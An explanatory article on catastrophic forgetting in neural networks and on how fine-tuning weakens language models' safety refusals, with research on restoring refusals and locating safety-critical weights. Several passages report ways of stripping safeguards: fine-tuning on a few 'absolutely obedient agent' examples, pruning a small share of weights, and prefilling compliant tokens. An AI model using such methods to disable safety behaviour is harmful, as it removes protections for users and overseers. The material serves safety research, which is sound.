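# Confining catastrophic forgetting so that a model's safety-relevant knowledge is kept

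## What does it mean to confine forgetting to part of a model?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new data makes a neural network lose earlier abilities. A network can almost entirely lose its ability to do one task while learning another, even when the new data don't contradict the old. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the abilities at risk include the safety behaviour developers trained into it, chiefly refusing harmful requests or answering them safely. Further training can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless.

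Confining forgetting means controlling what a model loses and what it keeps. Developers may want a model to learn a new skill while still refusing harmful requests, or to lose its knowledge of one dangerous subject and keep everything else. The "part" of the model that may change can be a group of its internal numbers, a set of directions in which those numbers may move, or a range of questions to which its answers may differ. Confining change in one of these senses does not necessarily confine it in the others, which causes much of the difficulty.

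### Weights, gradients and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The model converts text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines what it receives with its weights, and the last one produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The vector of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input.

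Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Many such steps on a broad collection of text produce a base model. Training it to follow instructions and behave safely turns it into an aligned model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a company's support transcripts, and the arithmetic is the same.

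Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use low-rank adaptation instead. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) froze the original weights and trained the product of two thin matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx, where x is the input, W is the frozen weight matrix, and only the thin matrices A and B change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with a rank of 8 hold 65,536 in total. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

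A model can forget what its frozen weights store, because the product that LoRA adds to those weights also takes part in the calculation for old inputs. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

The cause is visible in the training step, which contains the gradient on the new data and no mention of the old. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, work out the side effect of one small step:

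change in old loss ≈ −η × (gradient on old data · gradient on new data)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the new lesson also helps with the old material, and if it is negative, the loss on the old material rises. To test this, researchers sorted multiple-choice questions by whether a model already answered them correctly, trained it on those it got wrong, and then retested it on the rest. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, learned 191 medical questions this way and forgot 264, nearly half of those it had known. The formula roughly predicted which questions would be forgotten. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the researchers ranked the known questions that had negative sums. The model forgot 118 questions in the third with the most strongly negative sums and none in the third with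 the weakest.

Yang and colleagues split the sum into one term per weight and report that 50–75% of weights typically have a negative term. In their Qwen models the share is 47% to 58%, close to the 50% expected if each term's sign were random. The count alone therefore does not show that forgetting comes from a particular group of weights.

### Two weights and two examples

A model with two weights is enough to show the interference. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Example A has input (1, 0) and target output 1. Example B has input (1, 1) and target output 3. The weights (1, 2) fit both, so the examples do not contradict each other.

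Train on A until the fit is perfect, then on B alone. For a linear model, gradient descent run to the end on one example lands on the nearest weights that fit it. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the resulting update as

w ← w + (y − w·x) x / ‖x‖²

where y is the wanted output and ‖x‖² is the squared length of the input. After A the weights are (1, 0). On B they give 1, which is 2 too low, so the update adds (2/2) × (1, 1) and the weights become (2, 1). B is now right and A is wrong.

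| Stage | Weights | Output on A (wanted: 1) | Output on B (wanted: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After training on B | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| After training on B with w₁ held still | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

Both inputs use w₁, and training on B increased it because that was part of the shortest path to fitting B. The formula from Yang and colleagues gives zero for the first step because the loss on A starts at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. The harm builds up over successive steps, so checking single steps can miss it.

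How much a linear model forgets depends on the angle θ between the old inputs and the new. Evron and colleagues prove that, when one set of weights can fit both tasks, forgetting is ruled out for all such pairs of labels only if the inputs overlap completely or are at right angles. When a task has many examples, this condition applies to each of the angles between the two sets of inputs. In between, forgetting after one pass grows with cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), which is largest at 45 degrees, so the risk of forgetting is greatest when tasks are somewhat alike. Theorists still use this set-up. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) treats each new task as moving the model to the nearest point among that task's solutions.

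Real networks are not linear in their weights. But if a developer freezes a network and trains only a new final layer, which is a common way to adapt one, the output is linear in the weights being trained. For this case, *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) derives a formula that gives the shift in every old prediction before training on the new task begins. The calculated shifts matched the real ones almost to numerical precision. For full fine-tuning or LoRA, the formula is only an approximation that holds near the starting weights.

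The last row of the table shows the remedy that many later methods build on, which is to project the update for B onto the null space of A. A subspace is all the combinations of a chosen set of directions. The null space of an input is the subspace of weight changes that leave the output on that input unchanged. For A, these are the changes of the form (0, c), since A's second number is zero. Projecting an update onto a subspace keeps only the part of the update that lies in that subspace. The update for B was (1, 1), which is the sum of (1, 0), which changes A's output, and (0, 1), which doesn't. Keeping only (0, 1) moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 1). B's output is then 2, still short of 3, but further projected steps move the weights through (1, 1.5) and (1, 1.75) towards (1, 2), where both examples fit.

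Projection only works while the model has spare capacity. In a model with two weights, two old examples pointing in different directions would leave no harmless direction, so projection would block all new learning. Marek and colleagues saw a comparable limit when they taught Spanish to language models with 6 million weights while penalising changes in the models' old predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight was close to capacity, and could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

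### From addition sums to language models

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a neural network the 17 sums that involve adding one to a single digit, and then the 17 that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the second. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect in the network catastrophic interference, and traced it to the network's single set of shared weights, which also let it generalise to new cases.

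Early remedies mostly reduced the overlap between the activations for old and new material, for example by letting only a few units respond to each input. French notes that networks lost some of their ability to generalise under such sparse coding. Early work also found that networks that seemed to have lost their first task completely could often relearn it very quickly, which matters for the later discussion of removal.

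Continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a succession of tasks, grew out of this work. Its researchers describe a stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a model must keep old knowledge while still learning new things. They usually penalize changes to important weights, replay old examples, add modules for new tasks, or restrict the direction of updates. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), deep networks still almost completely lack the human ability to add skills without damaging earlier ones. Marek and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture of today's language models, on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed, as in 1989. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared.

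### Three aims

Research on language models has divided this problem into three aims, which differ in what developers want to keep and when they have to decide that.

One goal is to teach an aligned model a new task while keeping its safety behaviour. That behaviour is fairly narrow, and a developer can at least sample it by collecting harmful requests and the model's refusals. The same mathematics can also protect general ability during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat safety training as the new task and general ability as the old knowledge, and remove from each safety update the part that would disturb general ability. They say such interference is only one reason why safety training can make a model less capable.

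In unlearning, the forgetting is deliberate. Developers train or edit a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and keeps the rest. They use a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples it should handle as before, including harmful requests it should still refuse. The model should keep nearly everything it can do, and no retain set covers all of that, so collateral loss, the unintended loss of knowledge or behaviour outside the forget set, is hard to avoid and easy to overlook.

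Developers can also arrange training so that certain knowledge collects in a part of the model they can later remove. They then don't have to search the trained network for it. But they have to decide in advance what they might want to remove and be able to recognise it in the training data.

### What should stay constant?

In all three cases, something has to stay the same while something else changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) sorts earlier methods by what they hold steady: the weights, the internal features (activations) or the outputs.

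A chain of two weights shows that preserving a model's behaviour is different from preserving its weights or activations. The first weight multiplies the input by 2, and the second multiplies the result by 3. For an input of 1, the activation in the middle is 2 and the output is 6. Swapping the weights changes the activation to 3 but leaves the output the same for this and every other input. Restoring the first weight to 2 and raising the second to 4 returns the activation to 2 but changes the output to 8. Different weights and activations can therefore give identical behaviour, and an identical activation can lead to different behaviour if later weights have changed.

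The goal is to keep outputs constant because outputs are what a user gets. A model that refuses the same requests in the same way has kept its refusals, however much its weights have changed. Marek and colleagues therefore define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Distance in weights is a poor measure of forgetting. In the table above, the solution that forgets A is about 1.4 units from (1, 0), while the one that keeps A is 2 units away. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, found no consistent relation between distance in weights and distance in outputs in an image classifier. Successive stages of training that were further apart in weights were often closer together in outputs.

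Some experiments support focusing on outputs rather than weights when preventing forgetting, as well as when measuring it, though this doesn't guarantee that a method will do well. Hidekel and Raviv trained a small network on five pairs of handwritten digits in succession, with one output layer for all ten digits. With no protection, accuracy on earlier pairs fell by 99.6 points on average. A standard penalty on moving important weights reduced the drop only to 99.5 points, while a penalty on changing old outputs reduced it to 23.9. On colour photographs, the same output penalty still left a drop of 77.4 points. In a different digit test by Benjamin and colleagues, holding outputs steady beat one weight-based method and lost to another.

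Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well changes in a model's weights, activations and outputs predict forgetting. They measured output change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In a small image network, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of weight change and 52–55% for activation change. In language models, it accounted for 71%. They calculated it on inputs from the new task, so it requires no old data, but it is only an indirect indicator of forgetting. Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52, which means KL divergence explained about a quarter of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on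 one dataset and often with less on another, though each comparison used only six data points.

A developer might hold weights or activations steady because outputs can be compared only on inputs that someone has thought to collect. In the two-weight model, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 2) leaves the output on A unchanged. But the output on (1, 0.5), an input close to A that nobody listed, changes from 1 to 2. For a language model, that nearby input might be a harmful request in slightly different words. Freezing every weight would protect all inputs, but the model would learn nothing. A developer who freezes only some weights, or holds activations in place, hopes the protection will extend to requests outside the sample.

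When the aim is to remove knowledge, a model's outputs are not enough to show that it is gone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but their activations still represented those rules as equivalent to the ones that remained, and the models could still interpret them in a prompt. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Fine-tuning a bilingual model on one of its languages gave a similar pattern.

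## What happens to safety behaviour when a model is trained further?

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in two chat models, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained the models for one pass over ordinary datasets. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, pair instructions with helpful answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, teaches a language model to discuss images. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share rated 5.

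| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each before-and-after pair used the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so the prompt cannot explain the rise. A higher learning rate and fewer examples per training step generally did more damage. The damage was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

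Deliberate attacks weaken safety behaviour much more than training on harmless data does. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training it on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught it to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. Some later evidence on how safety behaviour returns comes from this obedient-agent attack rather than from harmless data.

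Newer open models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions. Training for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4% in the Llama model and from 7.3% to 63.6in the Qwen model. Extra safety training on roughly 10,000 refusals lowered both starting rates to 0%, but the same 100 examples raised them to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen. The learning rate was 2.5 times the one used for the Llama figures in the table, which may account for part of the increase. With LoRA, the two models without extra safety training stayed below 5% after 100 examples, but after 5,000 the Llama model reached 44.8% and the Qwen model 9.1%.

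### Is safety forgotten more than other skills?

Further training might simply weaken refusals along with everything else. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a model on a safety task and a capability task in both orders. They used the base Llama-2 7B model because a chat model's refusals would have interfered with the measurements. The safety tasks were labelling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not (ToxiGenQA), answering questions that invite a stereotyped answer (BBQ), and replying gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The capability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two sets of commonsense questions. They trained on each task for 100 steps and measured how much accuracy on the first task fell after training on the second.

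In all nine pairings of a safety task with a capability task, performance on the first task fell more when the safety task came first. The average drop was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for capability tasks. A few pairings account for most of the gap. Performance on BBQ fell 43 points after training on ARC and 47 after training on one of the commonsense sets, while performance on SaFeRDialogues never fell more than 4.4 points.

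None of these tasks measures refusals, and the question format may explain some of the result. Many BBQ questions can't be answered from the text, so "can't answer" is the right choice. ARC questions always have a definite answer, so training on them could teach a model to stop choosing "can't answer" without changing anything specific to safety. Ung and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. It rose more steeply after training on BBQ or ToxiGenQA than after training on the capability tasks, so the same change in the weights would do more damage. This steepness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though across only six tasks.

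They also found that forgetting was worse for statements about some groups than others, a difference that an average safety score would hide. When the model had learned to label toxic statements and then trained on a capability task, its accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims, whichever capability task was used.

Guo and colleagues compared refusals with other skills in the same chat models and describe the loss of general ability as comparatively limited. That description fits Qwen better than Llama. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, fell from 74% to 70%, while the Llama model's score fell from 69% to 55%. Refusals still declined more in both models.

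After their models lost safety skills, Ung and colleagues retrained them on a random 5% of the original safety data, about 110 examples for ToxiGenQA or BBQ, and accuracy nearly returned to its original level. This fast recovery suggests that the models still had much of what they had learned.

### Erased, or out of reach?

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that when a model's performance on a task drops, the model has often kept the relevant knowledge but stopped applying it to the task. They call this spurious forgetting.

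Their safety experiment used the obedient-agent attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After the attack, the share of requests that the model handled safely on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 0%. Training the model on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals raised the share to about 99%. The researchers reason that ten examples could hardly replace safety training that typically uses more than 100,000.

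That argument is weaker than it looks. Ten examples had done the damage, so it is less surprising that ten could undo it. AdvBench also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A useful comparison would be a model that had never had safety training, trained on the same ten refusals. If it did as well, the quick return of refusals would not be evidence that the old behaviour had survived.

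The better evidence comes from an experiment on facts. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a small model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

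To find out whether the facts were gone, researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training scored 96%. This suggests that the model had kept almost all of the facts even though it failed to produce them.

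A refusal, however, doesn't depend on a separately stored fact such as a birthday. Training a model on ten refusals teaches it the behaviour that the test measures, even if the test requests are new. The facts experiment therefore shows that spurious forgetting exists, but not that lost refusals are a case of it.

### How a fact can be hidden

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how new facts can hide old ones. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, such as a different set of home towns for each group. Then they fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then declined slowly and permanently.

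Invented scores can illustrate the collapse. Suppose that for an old question the model gives the right city a score of 5, another city on A's list a 3, and every city on B's list a 2. The model answers with the highest-scoring city, so it is right. The new facts all have answers on B's list, so the model first learns to favour that list. Old and new questions have similar wording and produce similar activations, so the model starts to favour B's list on the old questions too. If this adds 4 to every city on B's list, those cities score 6 and the model answers wrongly. But the right city still scores higher than the other city on A's list, so subtracting the 4 restores the right answer.

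The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each activation to a fixed length. As the shared push grows, the part of the activation that distinguishes one person from another shrinks. This doesn't affect the new answers at first, but once the model has learned the new people individually, it interferes with those answers too, and training reverses the push. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

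When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the small transformer's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, on real facts that it had known before fine-tuning. They split each weight matrix's update into directions and removed the largest one. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of equal size had no effect. The idea of a shared shift would have failed if removing the random direction had also restored the facts, or if removing the largest one had not.

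In OLMo, old facts returned on their own when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly chosen employers, but not when the new facts were about real products. This is because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. The two datasets also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

Palit and colleagues studied facts, not refusals. If the same mechanism applies to refusals, harmless instruction data would resemble the product data. Every example rewards a helpful answer, so nothing would push the model back towards refusing. Guo and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Their Llama model's rate of harmful answers was 75.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and still 71.2% after 5,000.

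### The link between recognising harm and refusing

Safety behaviour has at least two parts. A model's activations have to differ between harmful and harmless requests, and that difference has to lead the model to refuse the harmful ones. Fine-tuning could damage either part.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes knowledge of harmfulness from refusal behaviour in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each aligned model, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests.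 At the last token before the answer, the activations for harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. The drift was larger in models that had become more compliant, and largest for the requests that a model went on to answer.

The probe succeeded even in the most compliant models, so these models can still recognise harmful text. This doesn't show how much of the safety training survives, because a model can learn to tell harmful text from harmless text during pretraining, before anyone teaches it to refuse. Safety training mainly adds the link from that distinction to a refusal, and fine-tuning disturbs that link.

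To find where safety behaviour fails inside the network, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher information, which shows how strongly a model's output probabilities react to small changes in its weights. After they fine-tuned a Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples, the sensitivity of its refusals to one group of weights in the last layer had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for its answers to science questions. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which words each layer favoured. The score for words that begin a refusal still rose from layer to layer, so the signal to refuse was still present. But it was outweighed, because the score for words that begin a compliant answer now rose earlier and ended higher.

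The next experiment does not establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the last layer causes the failure. They copied the aligned model's activation into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer starts. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing. But that activation carries the result of everything the earlier layers did, and only the final decoding step comes after it, so copying it would restore the refusal whichever layer caused the failure.

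Zheng and colleagues locate the problem in the early layers instead. When they froze the bottom six layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat during the obedient-agent attack, the model answered about 1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.8% when every layer could change. The two findings may be compatible, since a change in the early layers can have its largest effect near the output. But they come from different models and kinds of training data, and they would lead a developer to protect different weights.

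Conflicting gradients, an earlier explanation, account for only part of the loss of safety behaviour, so screening training data by its gradients reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of openly harmful data. Training the three Llama models on these examples still raised the rate of harmful answers to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples.

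### The shape of the loss on harmful text

A fourth line of evidence comes from *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, in which Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the losses of three chat models (from the Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families) on each of many texts before and after fine-tuning. For harmful texts, the two sets of losses had a correlation of 0.99 after LoRA and 0.85 to 0.99 after full fine-tuning. For ordinary instructions, code, medical questions and reading comprehension, the correlation ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. Bach and colleagues conclude that safety behaviour survives in a part of the model that fine-tuning barely disturbs.

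The correlation is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. It stays at 1 if every loss falls by the same amount, so the losses on three harmful texts could drop from 8, 9 and 10 to 5, 6 and 7, making the texts much more probable, without changing it. In the LoRA models it was above 0.99 even though the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench had risen from 0–1.4% to 21–26%. A high loss on harmful text doesn't guarantee refusals either. The same researchers report that a standard unlearning method pushed the Llama-3.1 model's loss on harmful text up to 44, yet the model still gave harmful answers 22% of the time, while their own method produced a loss of only 15.5 and a rate of 3%.

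The repair method works well all the same. It raises the loss on a small set of harmful examples while limiting the damage to the new task. The step it takes is

change in weights ∝ H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on harmful examples)

where H describes the curvature of the loss on the task data, meaning how sharply that loss bends upwards in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions where the task is sensitive. Take a model with two weights, a harmful-loss gradient of (1, 1), and task curvatures of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The step is then proportional to (0.01, 1), which leaves the first weight almost alone. A plain gradient step that raised the harmful loss equally would do about 25 times as much damage to the task.

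H is too large to calculate for a real model, so Bach and colleagues estimated it from a short history of gradients and changed only the LoRA weights. They used 50 harmful examples for the repair step and others to estimate the curvature. Three rounds cut harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen, and from 21.4% to 0% in Llama-2. The loss on the new task rose slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2. The repair was less complete after full fine-tuning. Harmful answers fell from 52% to 22.5% in Llama-2 and from 42% to 10.5% in Llama-3.1.

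### What a repair costs

If fine-tuning has left a safety behaviour intact in the model but stopped it from being triggered, a developer can restore it with a short extra round of training. If fine-tuning has erased the behaviour, the developer has to teach it again, which requires the original safety data or something similar and may disrupt the new skill.

The evidence so far suggests that a few examples can restore safety behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This extends to harmless fine-tuning a result from Zheng and colleagues, who had reversed an attack with ten refusals. Even without training, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.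 Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge behind refusals is intact. But an apology usually introduces a refusal in ordinary text too, so a model without any safety training might also continue with a refusal.

Repairs that use few examples can still have side effects. In the two models with the most safety training, the 50-example repair after full fine-tuning lowered scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 11 and 13 points. General knowledge held steady or improved slightly.

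The timing of safety training may also matter. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data instead of adding them afterwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. The models and amounts of data differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result fits Ung and colleagues' finding that the order of training matters.

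A model whose safety behaviour has been repaired after fine-tuning may also be easier to push into producing harmful text than the original. Bach and colleagues tested this by supplying the first four tokens of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. The aligned Llama-3.1 model produced harmful text 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4%, and the repaired model 63.0%. Yet the repaired model refused nearly all harmful requests made in the ordinary way.

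## Can the parameters that carry safety be found and held still?

To prevent the damage rather than repair it, a developer could identify the weights that produce refusals and keep fine-tuning from changing them. Researchers have methods for scoring weights and for holding the high-scoring ones fixed. They can find a few percent of a model's weights whose removal destroys its refusals but leaves most of its other abilities intact. However, holding such weights fixed preserves refusals much less than the removal experiments would suggest.

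### How to score a weight

Deleting one weight at a time to see what changes would take billions of tests, so researchers estimate each weight's importance from gradients or activations, which they can calculate for all weights at once.

One standard estimate is the diagonal Fisher score. In the notation of *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), slightly simplified, the score of weight number i is

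F_i = average over examples of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

where x is an input, y is the answer, and θ stands for all the weights. The derivative is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes as weight θ_i goes up. To score weights for safety, a developer uses harmful requests as x and refusals as y.

Squaring the derivatives before averaging them keeps positive and negative values from canceling out. Suppose that on four refusals the derivative for one weight is 3, −3, 3 and −3, while for another it is 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. Both average to zero, which is normal at the end of training, when no small change improves the average loss. The squares average 9 and 0.01, so the refusals depend far more on the first weight. A few hundred examples can be enough for a stable estimate. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images were enough for its image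 classifiers.

Fisher scores are useful because they predict how far a model's answers will shift. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) treats the loss of safety behaviour as the KL divergence between the answers of the original and the fine-tuned model. For small changes δ_i in the weights, that divergence is roughly ½ Σ F_i δ_i², if each weight acts independently.

Weights don't act independently, though. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 49 quintillion entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most methods therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one score per weight. If a model's output depends only on w₁ + w₂ and each weight has a Fisher score of 1, raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 changes nothing, but the diagonal scores predict damage of 1. Raising both by 1 does damage of 2, but the diagonal scores still predict 1.

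Even the diagonal needs a lot of computing time and storage for a large model. Wan and Zhao (2026) report in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* that calculating it for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J takes 22 hours on one high-end processor and 23 GB of storage. They score weights by the average size of the gradient instead.

Two scores that take less compute come from pruning, which means deleting weights to make a model smaller. SNIP takes the absolute value of a weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activations it receives, and needs no gradient. A weight of 0.5 that receives activations of size 10 scores 5 under Wanda, while a weight of 2 that receives activations of size 0.1 scores 0.2.

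### Weights that matter only for safety

A weight can score as important to refusals simply because the model can't write English without it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran into this problem with Llama-2-7B-chat. When they deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six language and reasoning tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give.

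To separate safety from general ability, they scored every weight twice with SNIP. The safety data were 420 harmful instructions with the model's own refusals. The general data were ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, from which they had filtered anything related to safety. They then took the weights in the top q% for safety and discarded any that were also in the top p% for general ability:

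safety-critical weights = (top q% on safety data) − (top p% on general data)

If weights a and b score highest for safety and b and c score highest for general ability, the rule selects only a. Wei and colleagues applied it separately to each row of each weight matrix and searched over many values of p and q.

The weights that Wei and colleagues isolated made up less than 3% of the total. With those weights deleted, the model failed to refuse nearly all harmful instructions, while its average accuracy stayed above 0.5. When an attacker also added a misleading suffix or manipulated how the model picked its words, deleting under 1% was enough. They counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so the result shows that refusals disappeared but is weaker evidence of how useful the harmful answers were.

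They found the same pattern for directions in the weight matrices. Each matrix has up to 4,096 independent directions, and removing fewer than 100 of them, about 2.5%, was enough to break the refusals. In one case they removed six safety directions, after taking out whatever these shared with the 96 directions most important for general ability. The model then failed to refuse 71% of plain harmful instructions, while its accuracy was still 0.58.

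Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the probes were over 95% accurate. But deleting the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusals less, for the same loss of general accuracy, than deleting the weights picked by the two-score method. A probe can find information about harm in parts of a network that have little to do with refusing.

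In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) looked for whole neurons, rather than single weights, that served only safety. They found that these made up about 1.3% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat and 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the models had no system prompt, removing these neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 18% to 84% in the Llama-2 model and from 29% to 93% in the Llama-3 model. General accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 3.6 points, respectively.

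The rest of their count is less encouraging for efforts to isolate safety. In the Llama-2 model, about 13% of units served only general ability, 15% seemed to serve neither safety nor general ability, and 71% served both.

### From single weights to layers

Freezing whole layers is much simpler than tracking billions of individual weights. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identify a small group of adjacent middle layers in several chat models that they consider crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. To establish that such layers exist, they compared how the vectors for the two kinds of question change from layer to layer.

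To find where the run of layers starts and stops, they used over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless questions that look dangerous. They scaled the weights in a candidate run and counted how many harmless questions the model refused. If strengthening a run makes the model refuse more, the run probably contributes to refusal, so they could shift its edges to find the range with the largest effect. They then held these layers fixed while fine-tuning the rest, a method they call safely partial-parameter fine-tuning.

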